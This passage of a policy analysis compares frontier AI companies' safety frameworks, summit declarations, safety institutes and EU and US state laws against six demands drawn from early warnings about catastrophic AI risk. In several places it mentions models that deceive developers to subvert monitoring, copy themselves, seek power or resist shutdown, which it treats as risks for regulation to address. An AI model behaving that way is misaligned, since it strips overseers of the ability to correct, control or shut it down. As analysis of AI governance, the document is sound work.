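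Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) called security a "collective-action problem". If five companies have a model that can automate AI research and thieves steal it from the most careless one, the other four have spent a great deal on security and prevented little. This is a good argument for common standards but a weaker one for lower security at Google, because a particular thief may be able to break into only one company. It also barely applies to misalignment, since a model that undermines Google's control is dangerous whatever other companies do.

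The current rules partly follow this distinction. When Google judges whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less protected. The rules do not list this factor for AI research and misalignment. For security, however, Google may always consider whether its measures match what others do.

These rules are looser than OpenAI's competitor clause. Google does not have to announce that it relied on a comparison, and its security only has to match that of its rivals. If every developer adopted Google's rule, they could all keep security at the same low level and still call it adequate.

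Google has nevertheless raised its security recommendations. For misuse, version 3.1 raised the recommended level from Security Level 2 to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. Suggested measures include background checks and round-the-clock monitoring for intruders. The recommendations for AI research have stayed at levels 3 and 4 since version 2.0.

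### Verdicts on the six demands for Google DeepMind

These verdicts apply to version 3.1.

| Demand | Against the early warnings | Against version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name extinction or loss of control as the harm | Softened | Added |
| Treat the system's own aims as a danger | Softened | Added |
| Stop if safety cannot be shown | Softened | Softened |
| Put the burden of proof on the developer | Softened | Added |
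| Have outsiders check | Softened | Kept |
| Avoid a race | Softened | Softened |

Google's policy improved most on misalignment, for which it had no rules in 2024. It still falls short of the early warnings because it puts a model that could undermine human control in the lower tier. The policy now requires safety cases, which were previously optional, to meet the burden of proof, but Google's own staff judge them.

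Google kept its 2024 commitment on outside checks, but it had promised only to "explore" how to involve independent third parties. Two years later, Google still decides whether to involve them. The Gemini 4 Argon report has sections on independent external testing, so here too Google does more than its policy requires.

### Meta, Microsoft and other adopters

By the time Google published version 3.0, the basic design had spread, partly because of a pledge that Microsoft and fifteen other developers made in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies, including those of Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, and gives capability thresholds as the first common element. Meta and Microsoft both use such thresholds but handle loss of control differently.

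Meta first describes a catastrophic outcome, then works out scenarios that could produce it and assesses how much a model would contribute. In its earlier framework, a model counted only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so Meta could have discounted any danger that other tools also made possible. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it in 2026, is stricter because a model counts if it would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

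The 2026 version also adds loss of control, as Meta noted when it announced the change. Meta promises to publish how it intends its models to behave, including "acquiescence to shutdown" and no coercive power-seeking, and to test how well they comply. In its reports on new models, it must mention signs of scheming that training has encouraged. These commitments attach specific tasks to concerns that are recognisably Bostrom's.

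Meta's wording on stopping development has become less direct. Meta previously wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and its risks could not be reduced. In the matching sentence of the new version, it refers to a table of measures instead. Meta writes elsewhere that it would develop or deploy a dangerous model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", which still implies waiting for them.

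Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's compliance document, makes the plainest promise to stop of any current policy discussed so far. Microsoft writes that if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, "we will pause development and deployment" until safeguards are adequate. The promise includes no exception based on what competitors do, although Microsoft considers how much a model adds to already available tools when it rates the danger. Microsoft also decides for itself when a risk is too hard to reduce.

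Microsoft rates models low, medium, high or critical and re-rates them after adding safeguards, much as OpenAI did in 2023. A model must then be rated medium or lower before release. Microsoft's list of dangers includes loss of control, described as a model's ability to undermine human control until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. This seems to be a recent addition, because it was not on the list Microsoft submitted for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which ended with advanced autonomy.

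| Company | Outcomes covered | How misalignment appears | If the gravest risks cannot be reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2026 | Chemical and biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control | Loss of control as a risk area, with published rules on shutdown and power-seeking | Carry out a set list of measures. The earlier text said "stop development" |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, manipulation | Loss of control as a tracked ability | Pause development and deployment |

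Microsoft's policy includes every part of the template for misuse, from early tests to security measures and a rule for release, but gives less detail under its heading for loss of control. Its examples of safety measures are refusing harmful requests, giving customers guidance, monitoring for abuse and releasing models gradually to trusted users. These mainly address what people might do with a model, and none is designed for a model that is trying to escape its operators' control.

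## Government declarations, company pledges and safety institutes

Microsoft and fifteen other developers made their May 2024 pledge at a summit in Seoul, the second of four that governments held on AI between 2023 and early 2026. The summit texts and the American and British papers that preceded them are not binding, but they show which dangers governments were willing to name in public. The wording on loss of control became steadily more explicit between July 2023 and May 2024. By 2026, the summit declaration no longer mentioned it.

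### The White House commitments and the British guidance

In July 2023, seven weeks after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, their companies and four others made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) mentions neither extinction nor catastrophe. The companies promised to have people attack new models to find their weaknesses ("red-teaming") before major public releases, with particular attention to five areas. One area was a model's capacity to copy itself, listed between the control of physical systems and bias.

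No company promised a specific response if a model proved able to copy itself in a test. The commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any already released. The White House called them a first step towards binding rules, and the companies meant to keep them until such rules took effect.

In September 2023 the British technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and officials gave them nine headings, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces answers the company sent under that heading on 5 October, about two weeks after it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the government had quickly adopted a company's term as a category.

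The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, defined the heading as essentially if-then commitments backed by preparations to pause. It said thresholds should be precise enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached one. Google's term "severe harm" would fail that test today because it is undefined.

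British officials also suggested that developers send the government a safety assessment before training a model, explaining why the training run was low-risk enough to go ahead. Anthropic's policy at the time let the company continue until a test showed warning signs, so the British paper was closer to the pause letter on the burden of proof. The officials recommended testing for "controllability issues", meaning misalignment. They also recommended giving outside testers enough time, the ability to fine-tune the model, and access to versions without safeguards.

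But the government warned readers not to treat any of this as "government policy that must be enacted". It put similar disclaimers on *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), its discussion paper for the coming summit, and on its summaries of the summit's roundtables. Officials could write quite freely about loss of control because these documents did not require anyone to act.

### Bletchley

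The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and attributed substantial risks to misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

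That second phrase is stiff, but it covers both misalignment and loss of control. It doesn't cover extinction. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noticed the omission and still gave the wording "maybe B+", which seems about right. Critch and Krueger had worried that the topic might sound too much like science fiction for society to discuss, but ministers from rival powers were now discussing it.

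The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration resolved to study AI risks together and to develop their own policies, which might differ from country to country. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. The declaration did not require anyone to stop developing AI.

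### Seoul

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, were more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. "Propensity" covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The ministers also wrote of the need to prevent "misalignment". No other summit text comes as close to describing Bostrom's uncooperative agent.

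They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The sixteen companies signed a separate text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds. If no safeguards could keep the risk below them, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

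This is a real commitment to pause, and it makes no exception for what competitors do. It is weakened because each company sets its own thresholds, with government input only "as appropriate", and judges whether it has crossed them. The companies also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they explained the changes publicly. In the Seoul Declaration (copy on file at Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), national leaders merely "note" the company commitments.

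### Whether the signatories' policies still contain the promise

In December 2025 METR listed published policies from ten of the sixteen original signatories. The list did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, although a month earlier the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) had recorded a published framework for Zhipu. By METR's count, nine of the ten policies had conditions for halting deployment, but only six had conditions for halting development.

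Even those numbers depend on generous scoring. For example, METR credited OpenAI with a condition for halting deployment based on passages saying that an internal panel may recommend better safeguards and the chief executive makes the final decision. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also rewritten their policies since. The table uses the current policies described in earlier sections for the first five companies and METR's December 2025 survey for the rest.

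| Signatory | If safeguards are inadequate for release | If they are inadequate for development |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Pauses deployment | Pauses development |
| Meta | Waits for validated safeguards | Waits for validated safeguards |
| OpenAI | Holds back the model, but may lower the requirement if a rival has done worse | Halts at the Critical level, with the same exception |
| Google | Holds back external release until it judges the risk acceptable | No promise to stop |
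| Anthropic | Delays in two scenarios that depend on rivals, otherwise decides for itself | The same |
| G42 | Restricts deployment | Pauses if security falls short |
| Amazon, Naver, xAI | Have a condition for halting | None |
| Cohere | None | None |

Only Microsoft's policy still plainly states both halves of the Seoul promise. Meta's and G42's come fairly close. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies make the duty to stop depend on competitors, a condition that the Seoul text does not support.

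Both companies published reasons for their changes, and the Seoul text calls for nothing more when a company's approach evolves, so neither has necessarily broken its commitments. Vague drafting makes other cases hard to judge too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve of the policies that followed Seoul and found it hard to determine from them whether companies had kept their commitments.

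When the deadline passed in February 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge.

### Paris and New Delhi

Safety was the main subject at Bletchley and one of three at Seoul, but it got one paragraph at Paris. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy circulated three days before the summit, lists six priorities, including access to AI, jobs and sustainability. "Safe" is one of a string of adjectives. The draft commends the earlier summits and "note[s]" the voluntary commitments, as the leaders in Seoul did. The only danger it promises to keep addressing is the one to "information integrity". It has no proposals on thresholds and does not mention catastrophe, human oversight of models, or loss of control.

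The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, while 58 other countries signed it, Business Standard reported. Their reasons differed: a British spokesperson complained that the statement was unclear on global governance and didn't adequately address national security, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation and too much worry about safety.

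Both countries did endorse the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "safety". Its section on secure and trusted AI supports "industry-led voluntary measures" and notes that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important. Companies also made new pledges at the summit, but the first of these New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments concerned sharing data on how people use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

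A word's absence from a consensus text is weak evidence of any single government's views, because negotiators can include only what the most reluctant signatory will accept. Britain, for example, endorsed the New Delhi declaration although its own institute had been testing models for signs of loss of control. The presence of a word is better evidence, since no country has to sign. In 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries all chose to sign a text that used the word "catastrophic". But the wording of a declaration doesn't show what a government would do if a developer told it that a model was out of control.

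More countries also signed each time the safety commitments became weaker, although two refused to sign in Paris. This is surely partly because the later hosts wanted summits about development and access, which matter more to most countries than the conduct of a few companies in California. Those are legitimate subjects, but the change came just when the thresholds planned in Seoul were due.

### The institutes in Britain and the United States

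Governments can drop a subject from their declarations and keep working on it. The safety institutes are a better guide to whether they did.

Britain's safety institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay calling for a slowdown in the race towards what he called "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. The government told the UK Parliament that the institute would build the public sector's ability to test AI and research its safety. Its founding plan listed loss of control as one of four subjects for testing, alongside dangerous uses, effects on society, and the security of the systems themselves.

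The institute depended on companies' goodwill from the start. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let it test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three had not done so, according to a *Politico* report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its work on loss of control, the main concern of the early warnings, continued. That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and its December review of AI trends covered models' ability to copy themselves.

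In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 listed the ability to evade human control through deception as one sign of a potentially dangerous model. Days later, his administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's standards agency to develop guidance and run tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and in June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

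The centre still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under its new remit, it was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. The published remit did not include loss of control, though the centre's staff may well have studied it anyway. A focus on demonstrable risks fits Bostrom's treacherous turn badly, since testers would have nothing to demonstrate until it was too late.

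### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration moved partway back towards testing in 2026, for reasons related to hacking. On 2 June the president signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

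The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, 2026). Developers can then volunteer to give the government access before release, for up to 30 days according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

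This is a capability threshold set by someone other than the developer, which answers a standard complaint about the company policies. But the agencies measure only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at deceiving its overseers would not meet it. Outsiders cannot check the threshold because it is classified. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or permits, so it does not let officials block a release if they dislike what they find.

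Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that by mid-August OpenAI and Anthropic both had to deal with the voluntary review, though the government had not published its details. Such a review could still matter a good deal, since few companies would want to release a model that the National Security Agency had privately advised against.

### How China words loss of control

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance from a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team. Its wording on loss of control is among the bluntest in any government document. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that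 the September 2025 update made "prevent loss of control" a governing principle, but that China's binding rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The paper recommends requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain frontier safety policies. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged in December 2024 to test their models before release, but the pledges quoted in the paper contain no promise to stop. China has therefore named the danger without requiring developers to address it, much as Britain had in 2023.

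### Verdicts on the six demands for declarations and pledges

The table compares the early warnings with the strongest wording in the Western and summit texts of 2023 and 2024.

| Demand | Strongest wording | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Name extinction or loss of control as the harm | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control", at Bletchley | Softened |
| Treat the system's own aims as a danger | A "propensity to evade human oversight", from the ministers at Seoul | Kept |
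| Stop if safety cannot be shown | The companies' promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy | Softened |
| Put the burden of proof on the developer | The British suggestion that developers justify a training run before it starts | Softened |
| Have outsiders check | British guidance on access for independent testers | Softened |
| Avoid a race | International cooperation on safety research, at Bletchley | Softened |

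The verdict on stopping was close. The Seoul promise is as firm as the pause letter's demand in covering development as well as release, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can set them high. The verdict on racing is generous, because the signatories at Bletchley wanted governments to cooperate on research but did not ask competing developers to slow down or help one another.

Compared with those same texts, the New Delhi declaration drops all six demands. It cancelled nothing, though, and the companies' Seoul commitments formally still stand. The American government has since added something on only one of the demands, outside checking, through up to a month's early access to models that are good at hacking, if their developers agree.

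## What became law in the European Union and the American states

The summit declarations were not binding, but legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind the largest AI developers. The American laws build directly on the companies' own policies. California's statute states that the major developers already publish such policies, but that not all of them report consistently.

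A law can require a company to publish a safety policy, and can also require the company to follow it. A company could meet both requirements by writing itself an easy policy. A much stricter law would require the company to keep risk below a level set by someone else.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Publish a policy | Follow it | Meet a risk level set by others | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
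| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Full text to the regulator, a summary to the public if needed | Yes, for companies that signed the Code | Partly. The company sets the level, but the regulator can challenge the result | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
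| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | In force from January 2027, but policies and audits only from 2028 | Yes | Yes | No | The same as New York |

### The duties that fell away

California nearly enacted the strictest kind of law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept most of the documentation requirements but dropped the prohibitions.

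| SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down fully and promptly, from before training starts | Nothing |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Nothing |
| Take reasonable care to prevent such harm | A remark in the preamble that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Describe how the company uses third parties |
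| Write a safety protocol and follow it | Much the same |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Report them within 15 days |

Newsom objected that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only large, expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also selects models by size, so his objection doesn't explain why it left out SB 1047's shutdown duty, the provision that most directly addressed the fear of losing control. Bostrom argued that a capable misaligned system might resist being switched off, but a developer that has never built a way to switch off every copy of its model could have trouble even if the model doesn't resist.

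The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she negotiated replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law and dropped the ban. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

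Hochul had a point about specificity, since nobody had defined an unreasonable risk. But legislators could have answered it by defining one.

### What a developer must do in the three states

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

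The statute lets the company decide what its framework says, so a framework with a very high threshold for help with biological weapons would satisfy it as well as one with a low threshold.

The company also has to:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and disclose how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
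- report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework;
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and not retaliate against them.

One type of critical safety incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This reporting rule describes something fairly close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. Its weakness is that developers can report only the deception they notice.

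The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) largely repeats these duties. It shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and requires companies to describe their practices "in detail". It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write rules, including new reporting requirements.

Illinois added the audit that California and New York had left out. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must have an independent third party audit it every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The developer must publish a summary and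 a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit is a significant step beyond the other two states, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, but the auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year.

### The European Act and its Code

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code, including the computer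 scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement.

Companies can comply with the Act without signing the Code, but most of the relevant ones have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories must complete several steps before they put a model on the market.

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
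2. For each of these four, it defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
3. It decides how much risk is acceptable and justifies that choice.
4. It compares the model with its criteria, leaving a safety margin. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and for safeguards that someone, or the model itself, might subvert.
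5. It sends the EU's AI Office a report with a detailed justification for going ahead and the conditions under which that justification would fail.

Signatories to the Code "will only proceed" with development, release or use once the risk is acceptable. This commits them to pause until then, with no explicit clause about competitors. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it could not commit on its own to the safeguards it recommends for the industry, yet it had already made this commitment by signing the Code.

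The two are compatible only because each company defines "acceptable" for itself. One company might accept a model that gives amateurs modest help with a pathogen while another would hold the same model back, and both can comply with the Code if they justify their criteria. The Code doesn't rule out criteria that take rivals' models into account, but a company would have to explain to the AI Office why a danger becomes acceptable because a rival has already created it.

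The Code also contains duties that go beyond the early warnings. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. After release, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against those who test in good faith.

### Whether any of these laws can stop a developer

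Only the attorney general can enforce the main duties in the state laws, and only by suing for money. In California, a court can impose at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the duties cover.

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details. The state cannot refuse it on safety grounds, so the requirement is not equivalent to a licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

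The European Commission has much more power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

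These powers mostly concern the European market. The Commission could take a model away from customers in Paris while the developer kept training and using its successor in California. The early warnings were at least as much about what happens inside the laboratory. Signatories have promised not to continue development when risks are unacceptable, but the Commission would have difficulty enforcing that promise against a training run on another continent.

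The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice and says its formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough. It may not have the staff to do much else. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a later report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate for the enforcement it faces.

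### Weakening a policy and then complying with it

A company's framework might promise to withhold any model that can help amateurs make a pathogen until outside testers have tried and failed to break the model's filters. If the testers break the filters and the company releases the model anyway, California can fine it for failing to comply with its own framework.

A company can delete a promise from its framework, and once the new version applies, releasing a model that would have broken the promise is no longer a violation. SB 53 requires the company to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the justification doesn't have to be convincing and nobody has to approve the change. New York and Illinois have the same rule, and an Illinois auditor would presumably report that the company had complied.

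These laws penalize a company for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less. They do make withdrawals public. SB 53 was already in effect when Anthropic removed its unconditional pause promise in February 2026, and the statute did not prohibit the removal.

The European rules are harder to escape this way. A signatory must keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art", record how and why it changed, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The office could then conclude that the weaker framework no longer satisfies the Act, but it would have to be willing to argue with the company about what counts as state of the art.

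### A second set of company documents

The laws have also changed which company document matters, because California can fine a developer for violating its own "frontier AI framework" and the developer decides which document that is. OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, rather than its older Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's governance document, which serves as its statutory framework in California, leaves out the Preparedness Framework's duty to halt development at the Critical level. It promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. If OpenAI ignored the halt, California probably could not fine it for breaking its statutory framework. The state might still argue that OpenAI had violated the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, which covers statements in any document. But the governance document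 is firmer than the Preparedness Framework in one respect, because it has no competitor clause.

Anthropic likewise covers its statutory duties in separate compliance documents, the first of which it called its Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model text for companies to adapt, is organised around the Code's four risks.

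A company can now revise its voluntary policy without changing its legal position. It may write that policy more candidly, since fewer statements in it can lead to a fine. But this also means the most ambitious promises are likely to be in the document that is hardest to enforce.

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but the Code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's governance document covers it. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory, defines no tiers, and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. The Code requires measurable tiers for this risk and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The public text does not meet these requirements, but OpenAI calls it a summary, and the version it gives the AI Office may contain more.

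Loss of control fared better. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model, and OpenAI's governance document repeats those words. Google and Microsoft have used nearly the same phrase. The Code is the most likely common source, though the companies also read one another's documents. The Code lists resistance to goal modification and power-seeking among the possible causes, both from the old argument about why a capable system might resist correction. OpenAI's version omits these two causes but keeps misalignment and deception.

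### Objections and federal pre-emption

Companies have objected more to having others judge their policies than to publishing them. Meta refused to sign the European Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. Trade groups criticized it over liability, standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. The complaint about standards is reasonable, because the law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and hardly any exist yet for AI safety.

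In a June 2026 policy blueprint, OpenAI called for mandatory evaluations of the most capable models by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but said the centre should not be able to "approve or block deployments".

Many in the industry would also prefer one federal law to a growing number of state ones. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot itself repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and neither seems to have overridden the three statutes so far. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict and, more unusually, to the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

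The most serious federal proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, developers would have to hire federally licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's safety measures were adequate as well as whether it had followed them. An aide to Trahan told the AI policy newsletter Transformer, for its article *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, that the final bill would require companies to do what the auditors considered necessary. That requirement would hold developers to a standard set by someone else, which none of the three state laws does. Safety groups disagreed about whether to accept the block on state laws in exchange. Transformer doubted that the bill would pass, because House Democrats planned to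 oppose it and Republican leaders were sceptical.

For now, the states set the American rules. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the country's AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer is unlikely to write a separate safety policy for the rest of the country.

The sponsors of the state laws do not think their laws have solved the problem. On 3 September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking real companies, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, which third parties could verify. The five legislators, who had just written the strictest AI safety laws in the country, described such coordination as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe" and expected AI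 to advance faster than governments can act. They still wanted more legislation, but for the most urgent task they turned to a voluntary agreement between companies.

### Verdicts on the six demands for the laws

Both columns compare the laws with the early warnings.

| Demand | EU Act and Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Name extinction or loss of control as the harm | Kept | Softened |
| Treat the system's own aims as a danger | Kept | Softened |
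| Stop if safety cannot be shown | Softened | Dropped |
| Put the burden of proof on the developer | Softened | Dropped |
| Have outsiders check | Kept | Kept in Illinois from 2028, softened in California and New York |
| Avoid a race | Softened | Dropped |

The state laws are rated "softened" on the system's own aims because they require a developer to report a deceptive model and describe how it guards against one, but not to prevent the deception. They don't require a company to stop, but they enforce any promise to stop that it has chosen to make.

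Outside checks in Europe count as "kept" because the AI Office can demand access to a model without the developer's consent, a power no company policy gives an outsider. That verdict may still seem generous, given how few people the office has. The verdict on racing is the least certain. The Code bars signatories from proceeding with an unacceptable risk merely because a rival is ahead, but neither the Code nor the Act limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

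## Studies that score or code the policies

The American state laws let each company decide what its safety policy contains, so judging the policies falls largely to outside researchers. Several groups have scored the policies or examined their wording, and all of them found large gaps. However, they read different versions and used different criteria, and a high score is limited evidence about whether a company would ever have to halt its work.

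### What a grader would need to know

When Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) published *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* at the Centre for the Governance of AI, only four companies had policies to grade. They proposed seven criteria, made more concrete by 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. The criteria fall under three questions:

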